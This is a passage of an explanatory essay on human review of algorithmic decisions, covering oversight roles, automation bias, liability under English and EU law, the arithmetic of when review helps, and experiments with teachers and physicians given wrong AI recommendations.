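# Human-in-the-loop control of algorithmic decisions: roles, liability and effects on human judgement

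## What it means to keep a human in the loop

In human-in-the-loop control, software does part of the work of a decision and a person has to act before the result takes effect. Banks use it for credit applications, hospitals for scans, employers for recruitment and public bodies for benefit claims. They usually adopt it because software that sorts people makes mistakes, some of them unfair, and a member of staff who looks at every case should be able to catch them and answer for the outcome. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points to more than forty government policies in the United States alone that require a person to oversee algorithmic decisions or take part in them.

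"Human in the loop" has no fixed meaning. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, applies the term to people who guide a system, correct its errors or make the final decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use it both for a worker who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. The labeller improves later versions of a tool but has no say in whether today's applicant gets the job. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think this vagueness helps anyone selling a system, because the term is reassuring but doesn't disclose what the person does. They compare this use of the term to greenwashing.

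### A lender with 500 applications a day

A hypothetical lender receives 500 applications for personal loans every day. Its scoring software, bought from another company, uses each applicant's form, bank statements and credit record to produce a score between 0 and 1,000 and a proposed result, approve or refuse. Five members of staff each review 100 cases a day, confirming or changing every result before the customer gets a letter. In a seven-hour day without a break, that leaves about four minutes per case.

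A recommendation is what the software proposes. The reviewer is the employee who accepts or changes it, and an override is a reviewer's decision to depart from it. The firm is the lender, and the supplier is the company that built the software. EU law calls the firm the "deployer" and the supplier the "provider".

One applicant is a nurse who earns 3,200 a month. The software misreads the figure on her payslip as 320 and recommends refusal. The payslip is in the file, and the reviewer can open it with one click.

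### Recommendation and decision

A recommendation alone changes nothing for the nurse, who is refused the loan only when the lender makes a decision and sends the letter. On the lender's organisation chart, the software recommends and the reviewer decides, and the two roles look clearly separate.

In practice, a human in the loop has less control over a decision than the phrase suggests. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out that a recommendation results from a series of small automated choices about which data matter and what follows from them. A reviewer who sees "score 540, refuse" sees none of those choices. If she accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated, even though a person signs it off. Some writers call this quasi-automation.

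The EDPS cites a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's result. That alone doesn't prove they were wrong, since people should agree with a good recommendation. The paper still advises that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the firm should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and build its safeguards accordingly.

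Courts have also had to look beyond people's formal roles. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Data-protection law also has its own tests for whether a person's involvement is meaningful.

### In, on and over the loop

A person can have any of several roles in a decision, and the easiest way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens when the person is absent.

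At the lender as described, no letters go out if all five reviewers are ill, because each case needs a reviewer's approval. The reviewers are **in the loop**, and Baum and Laux call a person in this role a gate. If the lender instead let the software send the letters itself, while a supervisor watched the results on a screen and could stop any of them, she would be **on the loop**. If she were ill, 500 letters would still go out. Baum and Laux call her a switch, because she can redirect the process but it can run without her. An older and influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step on the scale hides a change in kind. They seem right, since a loan stops if the reviewer does nothing but goes through if the supervisor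 does nothing.

A person **over the loop** does not see individual applications. At the lender this is the credit-risk manager, who sets the cut-off score, chooses which applications need human review, and checks the monthly totals for approvals, defaults and complaints. She can change next month's decisions but not the nurse's. The label is less settled than the other two. Serco's vendor glossary, *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, uses it for someone who defines the framework in which a system operates. Ethics guidelines on the European Commission's website call the third approach "human-in-command", and Baum and Laux classify both periodic checks and rules set in advance as "on the loop".

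Whatever the role is called, the person's ability to change this applicant's result before it takes effect matters more than how much time has passed. If the lender holds the day's letters until six o'clock and the supervisor can pull any of them, she is on the loop with a delay. If she instead reads the log the next morning, she is adjusting the rules for later customers.

Crootof and colleagues draw the boundary more widely, counting anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including the supervisor at her screen. They deliberately leave effectiveness out of the definition because laws often put people in the loop without making sure they can do the job. A reviewer who approves everything unread is therefore still in the loop. Baum and Laux agree that a compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, but they reserve "overseer" for someone prepared and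 positioned to notice trouble and reduce the risk.

The lender's reviewer therefore has two jobs, helping to produce loan decisions and checking how they are produced. Baum and Laux expect these jobs to conflict, and one of their remedies is to add other people who oversee the process from a greater distance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes at least three layers of oversight: real-time oversight of single results, systemic oversight of how the tool performs over many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. A lender could assign these respectively to the reviewer, an analyst who looks for scores drifting away from actual repayments, and a compliance officer. The analyst might find that the software always misreads one hospital's payslips, which a reviewer with four minutes and one file would struggle to notice.

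### What a recommendation does to the reviewer

Automation bias means following a recommendation, or failing to act because none was given, when the available evidence points the other way. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice. For example, the payslip shows 3,200, but the screen shows 320 and "refuse", and she confirms the refusal. In an error of omission, she misses something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the lender's software also marks suspicious documents. It fails to mark a forged bank statement, and she approves the loan even though the columns on the statement plainly don't add up.

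Complacency is reduced attention, and it often comes first. After three weeks of sensible-looking scores, the reviewer stops opening payslips. She may not have made a mistake yet, but she has stopped collecting the evidence she would need to notice one. The EDPS, drawing on a 2017 paper about decision support in aviation, notes that people tend not to search for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse.

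Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate. It can affect even a reviewer who is paying full attention and disagrees with the tool. For example, a reviewer who sees a score of 540 might think it too low and raise it to 600, though she would have given the applicant 680 if she had worked from the file alone. Her override looks like independent judgement in the records, and in part it is, but she started from the software's number.

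People can also reject software's advice more often than its record warrants, typically after seeing it make a mistake. This is called algorithm aversion. A loan reviewer who once saw the software make an absurd refusal may start overruling sound refusals too, and lend to people who can't repay.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same office and even in the same person. A reviewer who has seen the software fail on self-employed applicants may overrule it on those cases by reflex, then accept its recommendations on salaried applicants without reading their applications to make up the time. Her manager could not detect either problem from an overall agreement rate of 90 per cent. The lender wants reviewers' reliance to match the quality of the advice, which Gaube and colleagues describe as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a tool that works well.

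Reviewers sometimes confirm bad decisions for reasons that have little to do with attention or trust. A reviewer may suspect an error and still confirm the decision because she fears the consequences of wrongly overriding the software. She may also want what her employer wants. The EDPS reports research on hiring and lending by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that included experiments with 1,400 professionals. Some participants got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, a preference that teaching a lender's staff about automation bias would not change.

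### Who may have to answer

Suppose the nurse loses the house she was about to buy. Four parties might have to answer for the refusal: the reviewer who confirmed it, the manager who set the workload of a hundred cases a day, the firm that made the decision in its own name, and the supplier whose software misread the payslip. The software itself cannot be held liable, because under English law it has no legal personality and so can neither owe a duty nor pay damages.

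The clearest short account of the rules in England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led body whose earlier statements courts have often cited. The Statement covers harm that nobody caused on purpose. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Four kinds of liability matter most for reviewed decisions.

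- **Breach of contract** is a failure to do what one promised in an agreement. It matters chiefly between the lender and the supplier, who can settle in advance how accurate the software must be and who bears the loss if it isn't.
- **Negligence** is carelessness that causes foreseeable harm to someone to whom the careless party owed a duty of care. The nurse would have to establish each of those elements, beginning with the duty.
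- **An employer's liability for its staff**, which lawyers call vicarious liability, makes the firm pay for an employee's wrongful act at work even when the firm itself did nothing wrong.
- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product whether or not anyone was careless.

In the United Kingdom, product liability generally covers software only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October 2026 on extending it to software in its own right, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports. The EU has already passed a directive that treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought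 forward by one day.

The directive would probably not help the nurse. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, it covers harm to people but not financial loss, so a patient injured after a faulty scan result can claim against the supplier under it, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan cannot. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) says that what remains is largely a matter for national law.

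### Two questions

A human reviewer reduces a tool's errors only by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a lender's software makes 500 recommendations a day and gets 25 wrong. If the reviewers correct 10 of those, their catch rate is 40 per cent. If they also wrongly change 19 of the 475 right recommendations, their false override rate is 4 per cent. The day then ends with 34 wrong decisions, nine more than if the lender had followed every recommendation without review. With a false override rate of 1 per cent, it would end with about 20, fewer than without review. Both rates are hard for a lender to measure, because people it refuses never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. Both may also change over the years if reviewers suffer deskilling, the loss of the ability to judge an application unaided.

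There is a real case that the reviewer's presence makes responsibility clearer. A named employee confirmed the refusal, so the nurse has someone to complain to and a court has a person's conduct to examine. The firm is also vicariously liable if that employee was careless in using the software, whereas nobody is vicariously liable for the program's own errors.

The person closest to an automated decision may take the blame when it goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues recount sixteen instances in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in control, and they suspect that the purpose may have been to shift the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight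 let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the results. In the lender's files, the misread payslip would appear as a refusal confirmed by a named employee, and unless the firm kept a log, nothing would show that she had four minutes to look at it.

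## Theoretical arguments about why human review succeeds or fails

The best-known argument against relying on a human supervisor comes from Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* discusses process plants and aircraft, where automatic controls do the routine work and an operator watches them and takes over when something goes wrong. Her argument rests on three premises.

1. Firms automate a task because a machine does it more reliably than their staff, so the staff seldom have to step in.
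2. People keep a skill only by using it, and they can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens.
3. The situations that the machine can't handle are usually harder than the ordinary work.

The operator therefore gets the hardest part of the job with the least preparation, and every improvement in the machine makes this worse.

Most of Bainbridge's evidence concerns the second premise. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a novice again. She also cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down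 numbers without taking them in. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

In a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considers these problems still unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one.

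The problems of monitoring a plant apply only partly to a loan office. A loan reviewer has to act on every case, while a plant operator may watch a dial that hardly moves. But if the software is wrong in only two cases out of a hundred, the reviewer may start clicking "confirm" without thinking, just as an operator can write readings in a log without noticing them. Her task is easier in another respect, because an application doesn't change while she reads it. A plant operator has to follow a process for some time to know its state, and Bainbridge mentions operators who came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant.

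Bainbridge also doubts that a person can check a computer's decisions at all. If a firm uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, she asks whose answer should win when the two disagree. She calls the monitor's task impossible, and allows only that a person might judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall. Her argument is convincing for some errors but not for others. The reviewer can see that 3,200 is not 320 without being a better judge of credit than the software. But if the software had read every document correctly and given slightly too much weight to the nurse's short employment history, the reviewer would have little chance of noticing.

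Competing tasks, like boredom, can draw a reviewer's attention away from the software. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, proposed a single model based on attention to explain complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This makes complacency look less like laziness. If the lender's reviewers also answer the telephone, a caller needs an answer immediately, while the software will produce a plausible result whether or not anyone checks it. Neglecting the software saves effort and usually does no harm, but reviewers who do so can miss an error such as a misread payslip.

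The lender could take the telephone away, which should help according to Parasuraman and Manzey's account. But the reviewer would then have only a hundred near-identical confirmations to work through, which is closer to the problem Bainbridge described.

### The arithmetic of review

A bored or distracted reviewer may still remove more errors than she adds. Take a decision with two options, such as approve or refuse. Changing a wrong result always makes it right, and changing a right result always makes it wrong. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Out of every 1,000 cases, reviewers correct 1,000 × *c* × *e* errors and spoil 1,000 × *f* × (1 − *e*) right results. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

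*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, with a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent throughout.

| Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 (5%) | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 (2%) | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |
| 10 (1%) | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

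If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, review leaves the lender with one fewer wrong decision and takes ten working days of staff time. If 2 per cent are wrong, reviewers with the same catch and false override rates leave it with about twelve more wrong decisions than it would have without review. The break-even error rate is *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate, which here gives about 4.8 per cent. For review to reduce wrong decisions at a 2 per cent error rate, the reviewers would need a catch rate above 98 per cent or a false override rate below about 0.8 per cent. At 1 per cent, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed unless she also made fewer false overrides.

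The table holds the reviewers' two rates constant, but a better tool could change both. If Bainbridge is right, the catch rate falls as the tool improves. The false override rate may fall too, because a reviewer who has stopped checking recommendations rarely changes them. A reviewer who confirms every recommendation has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, so she has no effect on accuracy. Rates that a firm measured with last year's software may therefore no longer hold after an upgrade.

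Counting errors also treats them as equally bad, which they seldom are. If *a* is the average harm from an error that reviewers remove and *b* the average harm from one they add, review reduces total harm only if

*a* × *c* × *e* > *b* × *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a hospital's tool marks 1,000 scans as clear, but 20 of them show a tumour. If radiologists reviewing these scans catch 40 per cent of the missed tumours and wrongly flag about 2 per cent of the clear scans, they find 8 tumours and order about 20 needless follow-up scans. Review is worthwhile if missing a tumour is more than about two and a half times as bad as ordering a needless scan, which it plainly is.

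Suppose the lender's software recommends 1,000 refusals, again with 2 per cent wrong. The reviewers approve 8 of the 20 good customers and about 20 people who won't repay. If the lender loses 500 in profit on each good customer refused and 5,000 on each bad loan, review gains it 4,000 and costs it about 98,000. The nurse would reject that calculation because it counts only the lender's loss of 500 from her refusal and leaves out her house. Choosing *a* and *b* involves deciding whose losses count, and a lender that considers only its own will tend to find that reviewing refusals isn't profitable.

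Firms can limit human review to the cases where the software is least certain. Suppose these are 100 cases in 1,000, and they contain 12 of the 20 errors. Reviewers who see only those cases correct about 5 errors and introduce about 2 new ones. The same reviewers made results worse when they checked all 1,000 cases, but now they improve them in a tenth of the time. This works only if the software is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, because a payslip it misreads with high confidence would never reach a reviewer.

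### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues disagree with one another about the merits of algorithms and of human decision-makers, but they agree that a human-machine system has problems that neither part has alone, and that lawmakers should regulate the whole system. They describe a mistake in policymaking that they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old formula for dividing up work, "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see something that an algorithm can't do and add a human to make up for it. The mistake comes from a common assumption that software plus a person must be better than either alone, because software is consistent and a person understands context.

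The "Fitts list" assigns people and machines the tasks that each does best. Bainbridge reports the criticism that this approach does not address how the two will work together or how the people will keep up their skills and motivation.

The argument for combining human reviewers with software tacitly assumes that each keeps its strengths. A reviewer who has already seen the software's recommendation may no longer form an independent opinion. Even if she does, the combination can make more errors than the software alone. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer working alone is wrong in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If she judges each case independently and has the final say, she corrects 45 of the software's 50 errors, or 90 per cent, but also overturns 95 correct decisions. The firm ends up with 100 wrong decisions, twice as many as the software made. Her independence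 helps only if she can tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right.

A survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, provides some evidence for this pattern. Overall, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They lost performance where the AI was better than the people and gained where it wasn't. That fits the example, in which the reviewer errs by overruling an algorithm more accurate than she is.

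### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from across the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. (Crootof and colleagues cite it for their figure of more than forty policies, but describe the policies as American.) The policies generally let a government use an algorithm in important decisions if a person oversees the result. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do this. If so, the policies permit governments to use these algorithms while giving the public little protection. They make flawed tools look acceptable, and when a tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the junior official who was supposed to catch it.

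Reviewers who miss 60 per cent of errors don't perform "reliably" by any ordinary standard, but the table shows them removing a net 22 errors per 1,000 cases when the tool's error rate is as high as 10 per cent. Green could accept this and keep most of his argument, because his point about legitimacy requires only that people get less protection than they expect. A legislature that allows such a tool because "a human checks every case" probably doesn't expect 78 wrong decisions per 1,000 to remain after the check.

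It is harder to know what governments would do without these policies. Some might abandon a bad tool, and others might use it without human oversight. Green proposes a two-stage process called "institutional oversight" rather than full automation or a general ban. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that the planned form of review works. The agency may not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It must then publish its justification, and may use the tool only after democratic review and approval.

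This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the tool, which seems right, since a benefit claimant can't run a trial of it. It would also force someone to measure *c* and *f* before the reviewers start work. The second stage is hard to apply to a private lender, which has no electorate, although a regulator could demand the same evidence. An agency also can't fully test how its staff will work with a tool until they use it, so the first stage would need a pilot, and a short pilot won't show the loss of skill and attention that Bainbridge described.

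### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that control over such a system is spread among the people who designed it, bought it and set its working conditions. Observers, however, look for the last human who could have prevented the harm, and so they blame someone who had little control over what happened.

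Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, connect the idea with the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an employee at the wheel. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, then misclassified her for about four seconds, partly because nobody had programmed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, roughly the minimum time a person needs to react. The driver alone faced criminal liability.

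The Uber crash only partly supports the argument. The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have braked without needing a warning. She had some control and apparently didn't use it. But the crash does show how narrow the search for blame can become. Uber had given her a job that required her to hold her hands just off the wheel and do nothing for long periods, which is close to the work that Bainbridge thought nobody could do well.

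The argument also depends on how observers assign blame, which researchers can test with mock juries. One party can also pay while another is blamed. For example, the lender might have to compensate the nurse for its reviewer's carelessness and still dismiss the reviewer.

### Three set-ups, formally defined

Chiodo and colleagues think "human in the loop" covers arrangements too different to share one set of rules, and they use the theory of computation to separate them. They model these arrangements as oracle machines, which are programs that can pause, ask an outside "oracle" a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different final results. The person may also stop the process, but Chiodo and colleagues don't count stopping as a result.

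- In **trivial monitoring**, the program asks no real queries. The person can let it finish or halt it, and that is all. Mathematically the program computes a total function, meaning that its output is settled for every input without the person's help.
- In **endpoint action**, the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program converts a problem into a single question and gives the oracle's answer as its own.
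- In **involved interaction**, the program asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can affect what it does next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program may consult its oracle as often as it likes.

At the lender, a reviewer who could only release or block a refusal letter would be doing trivial monitoring. A reviewer who can change "refuse" to "approve" is performing an endpoint action. In involved interaction, the software might ask the reviewer, "The payslip shows 320 but the bank statement shows deposits of 3,200. Which is right?", recalculate using her answer, and then ask about a gap in the nurse's credit history.

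Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not account for human limits. It treats twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance as nearly equivalent to a single choice from 2²⁰ options, although a person who can answer twenty questions cannot choose sensibly from a list of just over a million. The classification also depends on what the person could do, which may differ from what she does. Chiodo and colleagues treat the lender in the *SCHUFA* case as a disguised example of trivial monitoring, because its staff formally had a decision to make but looked only at the score.

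The person who acts on a system's output can have a real role and still fail because of the surrounding conditions. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris is an example, though it involved no AI. The alarm system sent a message that read "fire" without giving the exact place, so the employee who received it could not have located the fire by watching the screen more carefully. He was on his third day and working alone, and he had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to check. The guard went up into the wrong building, and the fire brigade was called more than half an hour after the first alarm.

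Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where the stakes are high, because the person can notice a problem early and change the course of the calculation. They also claim that this interaction brings an "unavoidable trade-off" between explaining a system and attributing responsibility for it. When the person makes only one decision at the end, an investigator can see the software's proposal and the person's response. But the person and the software influence each other during a long exchange, so it may be impossible to tell which one caused an error.

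Their detailed argument doesn't quite describe this trade-off. They say that more involvement makes the process less predictable, and therefore harder to explain, and also makes responsibility harder to assign. If both get worse together, a firm is giving up some of each to gain human influence, not exchanging one for the other. The claim makes better sense if "explanation" means two things. The reviewer understands more of the process while she takes part in it, because the software has to show her its intermediate steps, but an outsider who has to reconstruct the case a year later understands less.

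"Unavoidable" also seems too strong. An oracle machine is deterministic, so given the reviewer's answers, the rest of the calculation is fixed. If the firm recorded every answer, an investigator could rerun the calculation with one changed and see whether the nurse would have got her loan. The investigator couldn't tell how the reviewer would have answered later questions that came up only in the rerun, and software that adapts or behaves randomly would be harder to replay. But with a good log, investigators could still assign a fair amount of the responsibility that Chiodo and colleagues expect to disappear.

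### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer may have relevant information that the software lacks, though several of these arguments treat her as a slower calculator working from the same data. The nurse might explain by telephone that she missed payments during a month as a patient in intensive care, and the software may have no field for that. Green, who criticizes oversight policies, accepts that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances as an official can. He also warns that the discretion that lets officials consider relevant facts allows arbitrary and biased treatment.

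A firm can get some of the benefit by allowing an override only when the reviewer can name a fact that the software lacked. Suppose this halves her catch rate to 20 per cent but reduces her false override rate to 0.2 per cent. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, she corrects 4 errors in 1,000 cases and spoils about 2 right results, so review now improves the outcome. This fails if her screen shows only what the software has already read and she has no time to find out more.

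Another defence of human review is that being refused by a machine nobody can question may be a wrong in itself, even when the refusal is correct. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and he notes that people often get no notice of an automated decision and no real chance to challenge it. Crootof and colleagues include protecting dignity among the roles a human might have. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that writers on human oversight concentrate on the professional using the tool. He thinks it also matters whether the person subject to the decision has a chance to understand, question and change it.

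This argument supports some kinds of review well, but it is a poor argument for the lender's. The nurse doesn't know that an employee confirms her refusal and can't tell that employee about the payslip, so the confirmation does nothing for her dignity. She would gain more from a named person who takes her call, can open her file and has the power to reverse the decision, even if nobody had looked at her application before she complained. Such a system would unfairly favour people who are confident enough to complain, so the lender could also review a sample of uncontested refusals.

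## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers correct wrong recommendations

Staff in a working office rarely know for certain which recommendations were wrong, so researchers measure how often people catch errors by writing the wrong recommendations themselves. They give the same case to many people, vary one thing at random and see who corrects the error.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

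In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one pupil's answer to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list showing which of its five parts were right. For half the teachers, four parts were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

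| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22 per cent larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20, or about 14 per cent. Because teachers were randomly assigned, adjusting should change the result very little, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

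When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The interval in that row is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone doesn't show that the two cases differ. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

The teachers left much of the error uncorrected, whether the proposed mark was attributed to a colleague or to an AI. If their marks fell between the proposed 5 and the fair 8, they removed a little over half of the colleague's three-point error and a little under half of the AI's, even though the right and wrong parts were listed in front of them. This looks like anchoring. They removed even less of the lenient error, roughly 36 to 40 per cent. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism about a generous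 AI leads teachers to close the gap fully, but this seems inconsistent with an average gap of 1.8 points.

Some of that generosity may have been deliberate, from teachers who knew the answer was worth 2. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when grading. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year.

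Goulas and colleagues explain the result for harsh marks by suggesting that teachers take severity as a sign of the AI's competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and they accept that the answers are only suggestive. They also describe the answers inconsistently. In one place they report that teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both conditions, and in another that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. A school cannot safely assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will be its best reviewers.

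The asymmetry matters for adverse decisions because harsh and lenient errors hurt different people. A mark that is too low hurts the pupil, just as a wrong refusal hurts the nurse. If loan reviewers behaved like these teachers, they would correct fewer wrong refusals when the first assessment came from software instead of a colleague, but about as many wrong approvals. An overall correction rate could hide this harm to applicants, so a lender would have to measure the rates for wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

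The 22 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for lending, because the teachers judged a single exercise and a lender's staff may have their own reasons to prefer refusal or approval.

### Doctors who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial conducted with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary reference material. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

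Three assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors don't seem to have reduced its use.

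The average probably understates the effect of a bad recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the physicians given that set did as well as the other group on those three, they scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with errors. The researchers put the errors in by hand, so it matters little here that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. The physicians might have lost the same 14 points if the mistakes had been in a referral letter or a textbook. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the trial measured a bias towards machines. Every physician was offered advice from the same source, so the trial can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the content.

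To settle the matter, a trial would need to randomly assign physicians to right or wrong advice and, within each group, tell half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a colleague. The source would matter if wrong advice did more harm under the AI label, but if the harm was equal under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. The trial would also need a group with no advice, to separate the harm from bad advice from the loss of good advice. The 14-point difference in Pakistan combines the two because the comparison group received error-free recommendations.

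Existing studies already use parts of this design. The Greek experiment kept the wrong content fixed and changed its label, and its results support the critics on lenient marks but not on harsh ones. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors a diagnostic signal about urinary infections and randomised whether it appeared as an AI prediction or as the result of a familiar dipstick test of the same accuracy. The doctors decided on a diagnosis and treatment both before and after seeing the signal, so each doctor's first opinion serves as the baseline. In 2025, Goulas and colleagues registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, which adds the comparison between good and bad AI advice.

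For a firm, the dispute matters mainly because it affects how to respond to missed errors. A lender whose reviewers miss a misread payslip has the same problem whether or not they would have believed a colleague too. Warning staff about AI makes sense if they trust AI too much, but it would not address the problem if they believe any plausible figure that they haven't checked.

Other experiments have compared bad advice with no advice, and they suggest that people would often have done better alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical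 education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy well below baseline. The review says that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, but this must mean ten times the odds unless fewer than one in ten decisions were correct without help.

### Catch rates for mammograms

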